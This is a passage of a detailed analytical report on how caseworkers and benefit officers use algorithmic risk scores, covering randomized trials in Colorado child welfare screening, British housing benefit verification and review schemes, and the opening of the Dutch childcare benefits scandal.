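Some Colorado counties give caseworkers a risk score purely as advice, and no score triggers a mandatory screen-in. Caseworkers there decide in teams instead of recommending a decision to a supervisor. In 2024, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services listed Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties as users of such tools. In two trials in the state, researchers randomized whether a team saw a score. Such trials give stronger evidence of a score's effect than comparing decisions before and after a tool's launch.

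### Teams that decide together

Under state rules, most reports go to a RED team (short for "read, evaluate, direct"), a group of caseworkers with at least one supervisor. In the large county that Grimon and Mills studied, three or four teams met every weekday morning. Each had about five members, drawn from a pool of about 170. One member looked up the family's records while another typed notes. After someone read out the caller's full account, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. The team then talked until everyone agreed.

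The supervisor therefore takes part in the decision, and nobody has to seek her approval afterward. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score, but Grimon and Mills report that leaders did not monitor its use and that ignoring it had no professional repercussions, so the extra burden of an override, c in the blame calculation, was close to zero. A unanimous decision probably also spreads the blame, because a caseworker who wants to close a high-scoring report needs the rest of the team to agree.

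### A trial that used hospital records

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. When a family was first reported during the trial, software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown or hidden. The family kept that assignment in any later reports, and the average child appeared in 2.2 reports. To keep track of households that split up or merged, the researchers made the assignment by mother and gave children their mother's status. This mostly worked, although teams could see scores for 80 children who should have been in the control group.

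Teams noted the score in 73 percent of cases, and they may have looked at it in others without writing it down.

Grimon and Mills wanted a measure of harm that did not depend on the agency's decisions, so they linked the children to statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after the report. To build their harm index, they put the six counts on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the average so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

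The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores teams could see. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4.6 percent of the time (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others.

| Kind of visit | Average per child, scores hidden | Change when teams could see scores | p |
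|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six fell, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The trial is good evidence that the score did not put children in more danger overall, and moderate evidence that it made them safer.

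The largest change was among the children with the most hospital visits. About 1.5 percent of the control group had a harm index in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, and access to the score cut that share by 60 percent (p = 0.004). The researchers had not planned this comparison. They found no clear change in how often callers reported the children again or how often the agency removed them, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

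### Why the estimate fell from 29 to 21 percent

In the paper's January 2025 version, Grimon and Mills estimated a statistically significant 29 percent fall in injuries, using only the 3,431 children whom callers reported in the trial's first year. This restriction was sensible, because children who entered later had little time to appear in hospital records before the trial ended and teams could see everyone's scores. But the plan they registered beforehand did not name this subsample. The February 2026 version uses all 4,681 children for its main results, and the estimate drops to 21 percent.

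The newer version also withdraws a claim about inequality. Without the score, Black children, Hispanic children, low-income children and girls had higher harm indexes than other children. The first version reported overwhelming evidence that at least one of these gaps had changed. Grimon and Mills later found that a statistics command had mishandled the test. Their estimates still show the gaps shrinking by 50 to 80 percent, but the changes are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

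### Fewer investigations of low-scoring Black children

Access to the score seemed to change which children teams investigated, though the overall investigation rate stayed at about 30 percent. Among children with below-median scores, teams that could not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than a non-Black child, while teams that could see it investigated both groups at similar rates.

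A gap of 60 points is very large, and it rests on few children. The trial included only 170 Black children, and when Grimon and Mills divided them by score and by whether teams could see it, the smallest group had 23. An investigation rate based on 23 children has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and more if some of them are siblings who share one decision. The direction of the change is more believable than its size. For Black children at all scores, the estimated fall was 13 points, also an imprecise figure.

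Grimon and Mills saw no offsetting rise in hospital visits among the low-scoring Black children, but the group was too small to rule one out. After talking with staff, they thought a low score might have made teams confident enough to close reports they would otherwise have investigated.

### How a score could help without steering decisions

At every score, including the highest, teams investigated about the same share of children whether or not they could see the score. Grimon and Mills explain that the caller's allegation often matters more than the family's history, and that the agency already knows many high-scoring families. It had investigated 30 percent of the children with the top score within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

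Children could still have become safer if teams chose better among families with similar scores. For example, if 100 children all had a score of 18 and ten of them were in danger, a team might investigate 30 children and reach four of the ten without seeing the score, but reach six when it could see the score and still investigated 30. The team would help two more children without investigating more often or following the score more closely.

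Grimon and Mills found signs of such a change in the first-year sample. When teams could see the score, the children whose reports they closed had a harm index 0.074 standard deviations lower, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Because the agency had not investigated these children, the difference suggests that teams were closing safer cases. Among the children the agency did investigate, the share found by investigators to have an injury rose from 6 to 11 percent.

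According to the researchers, a summary of a family's past helped teams judge a new allegation because they needed less effort to piece together the history and could concentrate on the call. If the kindergarten boy from the opening example had a score of 2, the team would know at once that his family had little history and could spend its 12 minutes on the hunger and the alcohol.

The teams' notes give this some support. When teams had the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Nearly all the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those whose notes contained a question mark or the word "unclear".

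This part of the evidence is thin, however. The researchers chose their word lists after two more automatic ways of searching the notes had found no pattern. Discussions did not become clearly shorter, so any time saved must have gone into other parts of the conversation. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that looking up any number reminds a team to think about the family's history. One result counts against that explanation, but it comes from only about 250 children. For 11 percent of the children whose scores should have been visible, teams tried to look but the score was temporarily unavailable, and those children fared about as badly as the control group.

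The size of the benefit is harder to explain than its direction. Access to the score prevented an estimated average of 0.034 injury admissions per child. If the benefit came from redirected investigations, only the children who gained an investigation could have been protected. Suppose one child in ten gained one and no child was harmed by losing one. Each redirected investigation would then have prevented about a third of an injury admission, which is twice the total for an average child in the control group. This is possible, because a few children go to hospital very often, and teams had several chances to act when callers reported a child repeatedly. But such a large effect per investigation is also a reason to suspect that the true overall effect is smaller than 21 percent.

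### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the agency chose whom to investigate by score alone, because the law requires some investigations and rules out others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They divided the children in the control group into four sets.

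| | The score rule would investigate | The score rule would close the report |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers investigated | Use the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred, assuming the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| Caseworkers closed the report | Subtract an assumed benefit of investigating from the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred |

The assumption in the top right favors the score because it means the rule never hurts a child by canceling an investigation. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of benefits from an investigation. Teams with the score did slightly better than this best case for the score alone, as long as an investigation lowers a child's harm index by less than one standard deviation. One standard deviation would be a very large benefit, about twice the gap between children in foster care and the rest.

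But the difference was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the trial doesn't establish that caseworkers with a score protect children better than the score alone would. The comparison of investigation rates is more reliable, because the researchers only had to sort the children by score. Following the rule would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than caseworkers investigated without the score, and the researchers found no sign that the extra investigations would have reduced harm.

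They also considered a rule like Allegheny County's, with a mandatory investigation for every child who scored 20. When teams could not see the score, the top-scoring children whose reports they closed later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Forcing teams to investigate might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, they closed just as many of these reports, but the children's harm index was 0.44 lower (p = 0.071). With the score visible, the mandatory rule would have increased the agency's investigations by a fifth and prevented little additional harm. If that result holds up, teams can get most of the benefit of knowing that a child scored high without a rule that discourages overrides.

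### Douglas County: a score that arrived after the discussion

Douglas County is a wealthy suburb of Denver, with about 346,000 people and a poverty rate of 3.7 percent in 2018. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, explain why the county wanted a tool. When they scored old reports, they found that the county had investigated 46 percent of the children with the lowest score and closed the reports of more than 40 percent of those with the highest. Of the top-scoring children whose reports it closed, 27 percent were reported again and then placed in foster care within two years.

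During a four-week rehearsal, staff tried both seeing the score before the team's discussion and seeing it afterward. The county chose to show it only once the team had reached a preliminary decision. One worry was that a team that saw a high score first would investigate without further thought. Showing the score late protects against automation bias, but it also means the team can't use the score to decide what to focus on while discussing the family.

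Trainers told staff that they could still close high-scoring reports, but Vaithianathan and colleagues describe a plan for the intake manager and an administrator to review those closures as they happened. Reports that teams investigated despite a low score would get only periodic reviews afterwards. The team that Eiermann and colleagues heard worrying about a supervisor's reversal "because of the score" therefore had good reason for concern.

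The developers also found that the score may predict severe harm less well for Black children. Children who had scored above 16 were 3.9 times as likely as other children to have a later case involving a death or near-death, but for Black children the ratio was 1.4. There were too few such cases to be sure of a difference, but the developers advised telling screeners that the link between the score and severe harm varied by race. A caseworker who hears this learns that a low score may be less reassuring for a Black child, but not how much less, so she can't correct for it. Someone could still accuse her of ignoring the warning.

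Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the tool in a randomized trial that began in February 2019. The county planned to run it for a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Each morning, an administrator randomly chose which teams would see scores. A family that was referred again could go to a different kind of team, so the same child might be in the control group in March and have a visible score in June. This makes it hard to attribute a child's later health to the score. The pandemic also disrupted the trial.

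Grimon and Mills write that discussions became slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's researchers, add that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. They suggest that caseworkers may have been especially worried about missing harm.

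### What teams said when they disagreed with the score

The trial's researchers also had the county film some meetings, and 41 of the recordings were usable. Their transcripts cover the 207 reports mentioned in the opening section. Only some teams had access to the score, and Eiermann and colleagues read the transcripts to see what happened when a team looked at it.

When the score matched a team's decision, the team took it as confirmation and moved on. The researchers never heard anyone question a matching score. Teams found mid-range scores useless. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a team already unsure about a family learned nothing from an 8. The placement percentages on the same screen could have helped teams set a threshold, but nobody used them that way.

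When the score conflicted with their own judgment, teams usually looked for a reason it was wrong. They closed one report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, they discounted the score because they thought it reflected allegations against a biological parent, but the child was staying overnight with a step-parent. They also closed four reports despite their scores because social workers or counselors were already involved with the families.

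Many of these reasons were good, since a score can't show whether a family has solved an old problem. But others rested on guesses about the tool. For example, teams expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use these records. Teams questioned only the scores they disagreed with, so they may also have explained away correct warnings. The transcripts don't record what later happened to the families, so nobody can tell how often teams did this.

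Only two decisions visibly changed, both from closing the report to acting on it. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing the score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that the child's cuts might not be from scratching. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because another report about the child was already open. A score of 20 made one member uncomfortable, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open report.

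Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams investigated high-scoring reports more often, and found no association. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because their estimate is imprecise. The odds of an investigation at a score of 20 could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 3 times the odds at a score of 1. A score can also help a team choose better without producing such an association, as the other Colorado trial showed. The transcripts are better evidence because they show teams making up their minds and then keeping to their decisions.

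The teams were recorded soon after the tool's launch and knew that researchers would study the recordings. The county has since updated the tool, and experienced users may treat the score differently.

### Morning teams and afternoon teams

Haim and Vaithianathan used a third kind of comparison, from the large western US county whose screening teams were described in the opening section. After the county launched its tool in December 2021, teams could see scores in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. The team leader saw a number from 1 to 20, with a color from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high". As in the Colorado trials, the agency offered the score as one more piece of information.

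The effects were small. Teams with the score investigated fewer lower-risk families but did not investigate more higher-risk ones. For reports labelled "low", the drop was about 9 percentage points in the most detailed analysis. The effects came mostly in the first months and then faded, even though teams were using the tool more often. The researchers suggest that caseworkers had either learned what they could from the score or learned to disregard it.

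This comparison is much less reliable than a randomized trial. The paper's summary describes about 130,000 records, each pairing a child with a report, and a method that compares the change in morning decisions with the change in afternoon decisions. But the main results use only 6,845 records. The method was also impossible to use because, as the researchers acknowledge, timestamps from before the launch were too unreliable to tell morning meetings from afternoon ones.

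The researchers therefore could not check whether morning and afternoon teams already decided differently before the score was introduced. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, but the teams also received different mixes of reports. More of the afternoon reports concerned parental substance abuse, for example. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but some of the estimated effect could still come from the time of day.

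### Did a written warning make teams more defensive?

If caseworkers act to protect themselves from blame, they should investigate more high-scoring families once the score is on record. Teams in the Grimon and Mills trial usually wrote the score down, yet they investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams that could not see it. The recorded warning seems to have put little pressure on them because they shared the decision and nobody counted their overrides each month.

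Other results hint at the predicted effect. In Douglas County, teams with the score investigated slightly more high-risk cases, and both visible changes of mind were towards more action. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just above and just below each change of label. Investigations became more common where the label went from "high" to "very high" and the color from orange to red. Those reports had fairly similar predicted risks, so the label and color may themselves have influenced decisions. At most of the other boundaries, the change of label made no difference.

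Low scores may have influenced these teams more than high ones. The clearest changes were fewer investigations of low-scoring Black children in one county and of low-risk families in the other. Caseworkers may have closed more of these reports because a low score protected them from blame, as predicted, or because it corrected an exaggerated fear of certain families. If teams used low scores only to protect themselves, more of the children whose reports they closed should have come to harm, but the hospital records show no sign of that overall.

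### Why the counties' results differ

The benefits in one Colorado county don't necessarily conflict with teams' apparent indifference to the score in the other. The transcripts show whether a team changed a decision after seeing a score, while the hospital records show whether children were safer on average. A score might prompt a team to ask one more question about a sibling. If the team then closed the report as it would have anyway, neither study could count the effect. If the answer led the team to investigate, it might not mention the score, so the transcripts would miss the score's effect while the hospital records might show it.

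The timing of the score may matter most. In the county with hospital records, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before making a decision. In Douglas County, they saw it after they had already decided. If the score helps by improving the discussion, showing it at the end can't help much. Only the four-week rehearsal has compared the two orders directly, and it relied on feedback from staff.

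Douglas County also had less room for improvement. Before it had the tool, it closed only 30 to 40 percent of its reports without investigating, while the other county closed about 70 percent. When an agency already investigates most reported families, choosing them more carefully protects fewer additional children. Douglas County's families were also at lower risk on average, so a trial there would need more families to detect any effect on health.

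The tools' developers were more involved in some studies than in others. Rhema Vaithianathan led the work on the tools in both Colorado trials and is an author of the morning and afternoon study. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they tested, but Vaithianathan's research center supplied the scores and the random assignments. Their trial is part of a research program that she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. The Douglas County trial had independent evaluators, and none of the researchers who analyzed the transcripts had helped develop the tool.

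The most favorable result comes from a trial in which the developers took part, and the independent researchers found less benefit. But the study with a developer among its authors also reports weak and fading effects, and random assignment and outside hospital records leave less room for bias than a before-and-after comparison would. An independent repeat of the hospital trial would help more than further argument about the developers' involvement. If the fall in injuries really is about 21 percent, and the new data are as variable as the old, the repeat would need about 11,500 children to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the 5 percent significance level.

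## Great Britain: risk scores for housing benefit claims

Benefit officers in Great Britain also work with risk scores, but under different rules about overriding them. When an officer checks a new claim, she may treat it as riskier than its score indicates, but not as less risky. When she reviews existing awards, her council has some choice over which high-scoring ones to review, but the government pays the council to complete a set number of reviews. If mistakes are made, a tenant can lose the payments that cover her rent, and sometimes her home, or public money can go to people who aren't entitled to it.

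Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) explains in its *Housing Benefit subsidy claims good practice guide* (2015) that councils have a statutory duty to run it. Under DWP's rules, a council decides each claim, pays the tenant or landlord, and reclaims most of the money from DWP as a subsidy. Most working-age tenants have moved to Universal Credit, a newer benefit that DWP runs itself.

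### Officers can raise a new claim's risk but not lower it

Risk-based verification sorts new claims into low, medium and high risk, and the category determines how much proof the claimant must provide. DWP issued guidance on it as circular S11/2011, one of its *Housing Benefit subsidy circulars 2011* (2011). In April 2012 DWP let all councils adopt the method voluntarily, according to its *Local Authority Insight Survey*. The civil liberties campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* that a third of councils used it at one time. The group also claimed that councils had scored 540,000 applicants for housing benefit or council tax support, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Campaign group calls for public register of algorithms used by councils*.

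Councils buy the software from commercial suppliers such as TransUnion, a credit reference agency, and Xantura, a data science firm. It measures how closely an application resembles earlier fraudulent ones. The inputs to Xantura's model include the claimant's age, gender, number of children, type of neighborhood and previous claims. The supplier sets the weights and keeps them secret, and claimants never learn their scores. Claimants rated low-risk may only have to send copies of documents, while those rated high-risk have to produce originals and may get a phone call or a home visit.

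Xantura gave some councils descriptions of the typical claimants in each risk category. Low-risk claimants were more likely to be single men under 25 who were out of work. High-risk claimants were typically couples aged 35 to 54, many of them working part-time or not at all, and often with a previous claim. The burden of proof therefore falls unevenly across these groups, but the descriptions don't show whether real differences in fraud justify this.

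According to Big Brother Watch, officers cannot lower a score that looks wrong, although they can raise it in some circumstances. Suppose a couple claims housing benefit for the second time. The officer handled their first claim and remembers that every document was in order, but the software rates them as high risk. She still has to ask for the original documents, whereas in Allegheny County a supervisor could approve an override. If the software had rated the couple as low risk and a payslip looked altered, she could have raised their score.

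There is a plausible case for such a rule. It stops an officer from approving a friend's claim without proper checks, or from downgrading difficult cases to clear a backlog. It also lets a council show its auditors that every claim received at least the checks its category required.

But under this rule, an officer has no choice about making a needless demand of a high-risk claimant, so the responsibility lies with the council that adopted the policy and the supplier that set the weights. She can fairly be blamed only for not being stricter, for example if a claim she left as low-risk turns out to be fraudulent.

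The council may not be able to explain the demand either, since Big Brother Watch found that many councils did not understand how the profiling worked. That could leave a responsibility gap, because the officer who knows the claimant can't lower the score, the council that can drop the policy doesn't know the weights, and the supplier that knows the weights never meets the claimant.

The rule also makes the checks stricter on average. If an officer spots ten wrong scores, five too high and five too low, she can add checks where the score is too low but can't remove them where it is too high. If the model scores a particular group too high, officers can't reduce the disparity by overriding those scores, as caseworkers did for Black families in Allegheny County. The council also loses information, because it has no record of the high scores that officers would have lowered.

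The score determines only how much proof the council asks for. An officer still decides whether the claimant is entitled to benefit, and claimants who can produce their documents should receive the same amount whatever their score. The rule does most harm to people who are entitled but can't produce the papers quickly or at all.

### Using a score to choose which awards to review

The second kind of score applies to people who already receive housing benefit. DWP (2018) described an optional monthly report that grouped each council's claims by their estimated probability of being incorrect. Two years later the department relaunched the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative, which pays councils to do full case reviews. Participating councils shared 200,000 reviews in the first year, according to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative funding* (2020). Participation became mandatory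 in the third year, and the target rose to 400,000 reviews a year.

Every month DWP scored and ranked every live claim and marked the 400,000 highest in the country. In a full review, an officer goes through all the details of a claim again, asks the claimant for evidence and recalculates the award.

DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2025* (2024) explains that the model identifies claims with a high likelihood of a change in circumstances, "and not of an overpayment occurring". A change need not lead to an overpayment, because claimants are supposed to report changes. Suppose the model predicts that a tenant's circumstances will change within the year. She gets a new job in June and tells the council the same week, so a review in September finds nothing wrong even though the prediction was correct.

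Claims for supported accommodation, where tenants receive care or supervision along with their housing, get high risk scores. The awards are large, and DWP says in its *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative*, a set of answers to councils' questions, that they are two to three times more likely to end. But many councils have arrangements with the housing providers and hear about changes as they happen. After councils pointed this out, DWP allowed councils with reliable arrangements to choose lower-risk claims instead.

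Councils could skip other high-scoring claims too, particularly those they had reviewed within the past year. Big Brother Watch describes this discretion as very limited. DWP's wording for 2024 is looser. It lets councils use local knowledge but asks them to start with the highest scores where practicable. An officer who skipped a claim still had to review another one, because DWP monitored how many reviews a council completed and could take back funding if it fell short. Allegheny's analytics team counted overrides of the score. Counting completed reviews instead puts less pressure on an officer to agree with the score about a particular tenant, but more pressure on her to review somebody.

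### What the figure of 200,000 counts

In June 2024 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published figures it had obtained from DWP. Its *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that 34 percent of reviewed claimants were receiving the wrong amount, compared with 68 percent in the pilot that DWP had used to justify the scheme.

The headline figure of 200,000 counts only the reviews of correct awards beyond the number the pilot had implied. Over three years, councils reviewed almost 380,000 people whose awards were correct. If these were the 66 percent of reviews that found no change, councils carried out about 576,000 reviews in total. At the pilot's rate of 32 percent, about 184,000 would have found no change, roughly 196,000 fewer than did. The group's estimate of £4.4 million spent on pointless checks also appears to cover only this excess,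 because 200,000 reviews at the department's rate of £21.43 cost about £4.3 million. All 380,000 would have cost about £8.1 million.

The 34 percent figure may be too high. DWP told councils they could count a review as a "successful review outcome" if the claimant did not respond and the council ended her benefit. It also told them to attribute any change recorded during a review to the review, whatever the actual reason. Some of the apparent successes could therefore involve claimants who were entitled to the benefit but never opened the letter, or who would have reported a change anyway.

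A model that is wrong two times in three can still be useful. To judge it, one would need to know how often a review of a randomly chosen claim finds an error. If that rate were 10 percent, the score would more than triple the officers' success rate, but if it were 30 percent, they could do almost as well by choosing claims at random.

In its circular to councils that year, DWP called the score a "good predictor" of unreported changes and said that reviewing high-risk claims would bring the greatest return. This defends the score's ranking of claims, which could be accurate even if the pilot's success rate was far too optimistic, but it doesn't explain why the rate halved.

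### The cost of 100 reviews

DWP based its payment of £21.43 on a 57-minute review. Councils in the pilot had reported an average of 24 minutes, but the department added time for complex cases, appeals and debt collection. The following figures for 100 reviews use the longer time.

| | At the pilot's success rate | At the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that change the award | 68 | 34 |
| Reviews that change nothing | 32 | 66 |
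| Officers' time on all reviews | 95 hours | 95 hours |
| Officers' time on reviews that change nothing | 30 hours | 63 hours |
| Cost to DWP per changed award | £32 | £63 |

A review that finds nothing needs no debt collection, so 63 hours is probably too high. At 24 minutes each, those 66 reviews would take 26 hours.

This is still a good investment for public finances. The average overpayment in the pilot was £1,362, so a review that costs £21.43 breaks even on average if it has a 1.6 percent chance of finding an overpayment of that size (21.43 ÷ 1,362), assuming the claimant eventually repays the money. An agency that counts only its own costs therefore has little reason to worry about needless reviews.

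That calculation leaves out the burden of a review on the claimant, in time, worry and lost documents. If that burden is valued at k pounds, the threshold becomes (21.43 + k) ÷ 1,362, or 8.9 percent if k is £100. Since 34 percent is well above that, the number of needless reviews is not by itself a strong argument for stopping them, unless k is much higher.

The review letter usually gives a claimant one month to send documents. If she doesn't, the council can suspend her benefit and later end it, and Big Brother Watch says that this has happened to thousands of people. If two entitled tenants among 100 people reviewed miss the letter and each loses £120 a week for ten weeks, together they fall £2,400 behind with their rent, more than the £2,143 that DWP pays for all 100 reviews. An officer who phones before suspending a payment could prevent most of that harm, but the call takes time and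 doesn't complete a review any sooner.

### Reviewing every pensioner's claim

By 2026 the department had largely stopped using the score to decide who gets a review, apparently because the caseload was shrinking. DWP's *The Welfare Reform Act 2012 (Revised)* (2025) describes an order ending working-age housing benefit for some claimants outside temporary accommodation and specified accommodation, which includes supported housing. In a separate statement to the UK Parliament, a minister announced the intention to close income-related Employment and Support Allowance and "applicable Housing Benefit" on 30 June 2026. The allowance is an older benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work.

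For the year to March 2027, councils are to review every standard pension-age claim, except those that only involve Savings Credit, a top-up for pensioners with modest savings. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) sets aside about £10.3 million, enough for roughly 340,000 reviews at £30.13 each. The department still sends out a score for every claim, but councils do not have to review claims in score order.

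An officer therefore decides only when to review a pensioner's claim, and no longer whether to review it. The order still matters because reviewing an overpaid claim ten months later can add nearly £1,500 to what the claimant owes, based on the average weekly change of £34.04 found in the pilot. But if DWP has told the officer's council to use its own knowledge and experience, nobody can accuse her of ignoring a warning.

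Reviewing everyone also prevents the model from singling out one group of pensioners, but people whose awards are correct still have to answer the letter. Cheshire East Council's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* lets claimants confirm by phone that nothing has changed, which takes very little effort. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* assures claimants that selection does not imply suspicion, but warns that the council will suspend the claim of anyone who doesn't complete the review within a month. DWP now pays councils an extra £2.68 a review to tell claimants the outcome, even when the award stays the same.

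Councils were still processing new housing benefit claims in early 2026. They processed 110,000 between January and March, according to DWP's *LA Welfare Direct 8/2026 lite* (2026), though it is unclear how many went through risk-based verification.

### The Information Commissioner finds no evidence of harm

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, looked into the use of algorithms in welfare after critics raised concerns. It consulted software suppliers, DWP and 11 councils. In January 2023 its deputy commissioner reported no evidence that the algorithms had harmed claimants or cost them money (Bonner, 2023, *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities*). The ICO understood that there was "meaningful human involvement" before any final decision on entitlement. Many suppliers said their products were simple algorithms for reducing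 paperwork and did not use AI.

One objection is that a claimant can be harmed long before a final decision on entitlement. She may have to find original documents or go without rent money during a suspension, and an officer's later decision doesn't undo a month's delay. If officers can't lower a high score, they also can't judge whether a high-risk claimant should have to meet the stricter standard of proof.

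The inquiry's methods also limited what it could find. The ICO's redacted *Inquiry Closure Record* says that fact-finding began with the suppliers, whose answers shaped the questions to councils. The ICO left each council to judge whether it needed such a system and did not use its regulatory powers. Bonner's list of those consulted does not include claimants. An inquiry that asks suppliers and councils can establish how a system is supposed to work, but it is less likely to hear from a tenant who lost her benefit over an unanswered letter.

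It is also hard to tell how closely the ICO examined the department's own systems. DWP cited the finding in its annual report as if it covered the whole benefits system, although Bonner had written about councils. In reply to a freedom of information request about this, ICO (2023) said that the inquiry had considered "any relevant systems" used by DWP, but withheld its letter to the department and some of its findings. Qian (2025), in *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System*, writes that the inquiry did little to calm public anxiety.

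None of this shows that the ICO was wrong about discrimination. Big Brother Watch later obtained data from the councils with the most claimants and found that working-age men received a disproportionate share of the reviews. The group accepts that these men could also have been the most likely to have incorrect awards. The 2024 success rate is stronger evidence against the claim that there was no harm, but it came more than a year after the inquiry ended.

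### Who answers for a wrong suspension

A tenant who loses her benefit has to challenge the council. Local Government Lawyer's *Council agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit after unlawful termination* describes a case in which Wandsworth Council, in London, asked a claimant for proof of income and more than a year of Universal Credit calculations. When she did not provide them, the council ended her award, and she fell more than £20,000 behind with her rent. Her barrister suspected that the department's score had prompted the review, but nobody has shown that it did.

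Her lawyers sent the council a draft of their case for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The council then conceded that the decision was unlawful and awarded her more than £19,000 in backdated benefit, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *Local authority agrees to pay £19k in housing benefit*. Even if a score did select her, it would not have required the council to demand those documents or to end her benefit when they didn't arrive, so the council was right to answer for those decisions.

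A claimant can complain about how her council handled a review, but she will find it harder to challenge DWP, which chose the model for selecting claims and the number of reviews. In *London Borough of Waltham Forest (24 005 267)*, on a complaint from a "Ms B", the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman noted that DWP makes the reviews mandatory. Yet the ombudsman was investigating the council, which had to supply documents and comments.

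Under DWP's accuracy indicator, a council could improve its score by wrongly ending a claim. The indicator divides the benefit reductions a council achieves by those the department expected. It counts only reductions, because the department believes that undetected reductions far outweigh undetected increases. Ending an award of £120 a week counts as a £120 reduction, more than three times the average change in the pilot. A claim counts as terminated once it has been missing from the council's returns for two months, so if a tenant wins her benefit back after three months, the termination may already have improved the council's score.

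Qian argues that claimants should be able to sue public authorities for negligently designing or operating such systems. The argument draws on *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which Britain's highest court separated policy decisions, such as running an open institution for young offenders, from the daily work of supervising them, where the authorities had to take reasonable care. By analogy, a court might not question the decision to check housing benefit claims, but might ask whether DWP was careless in relying on a pilot whose results did not hold up. No British court has accepted this argument for benefit scores. An Australian class action over Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly accused welfare recipients of owing money, settled before any ruling on negligence.

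### Who pays for an overpayment

If nobody finds an overpayment, the council receives its usual subsidy, the public bears the cost, and no one has to answer for it. When an officer finds an overpayment caused by the claimant's mistake or fraud, DWP pays only 40 percent of the usual subsidy on that money, but the council may keep whatever it recovers from the claimant.

On an overpayment of £1,362, the council therefore loses £817 in subsidy and has to recover 60 percent of the debt to break even. If it recovers half, it is £136 worse off than if the officer had found nothing. If it recovers 67 percent, it gains about £95. DWP quotes 67 percent as the average recovery rate in one answer to councils and 88 percent in the next. When councils complained that they could not recover enough, DWP refused to change the penalty.

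This gives a council with poor debt collection a reason not to look too hard for mistakes, while the department's performance checks push it to find more. An officer can do her job perfectly and still lose her council money. The council that finds the mistake also bears the penalty, even though the claimant made it. DWP says councils are legally required to get claims right, and it offers them free advice on recovering debts.

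### Little evidence on how officers use the scores

No known study has compared British benefit officers' decisions with and without a score, as researchers did in Colorado, or recorded officers discussing one. DWP's survey asked councils whether they had adopted risk-based verification and what they thought of it, so its results don't show what officers do when they doubt a claim's risk category. Bennett and Meers (2025) note in *Devolving digitalisation* that research on digital welfare has focused more on national systems than on councils. It is therefore unclear how often officers raise a claim's category, whether they see a high score as evidence of fraud, or whether they are quicker to suspend a claimant who has one.

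Campaigners have had the same difficulty. In the forum thread *Housing Benefit Accuracy Award Algorithm*, an investigator from Big Brother Watch asked welfare advisers for help and described the practical effect of the reviews as "a key piece of the puzzle" that was still missing.

Researchers could answer some of these questions from the department's records, which include both the monthly scores and the results of the reviews. But the department's 2026 instructions make that harder by requiring officers to record every full review as a "High Risk Score Case Referral", even if they chose the claim for some other reason. A researcher who relied on that label would count the result of an officer's own hunch as a success or failure of the score.

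## The Netherlands: benefit officials who could not see the reasons for a score

From April 2013 to November 2019, officials at the Dutch tax authority reviewed applications for childcare and rent allowances that a model had selected. Unlike British benefit officers, who can see which risk category a claim is in, they saw neither a score nor the reasons for it. The model became notorious as part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and reclaimed sums that many could not repay.

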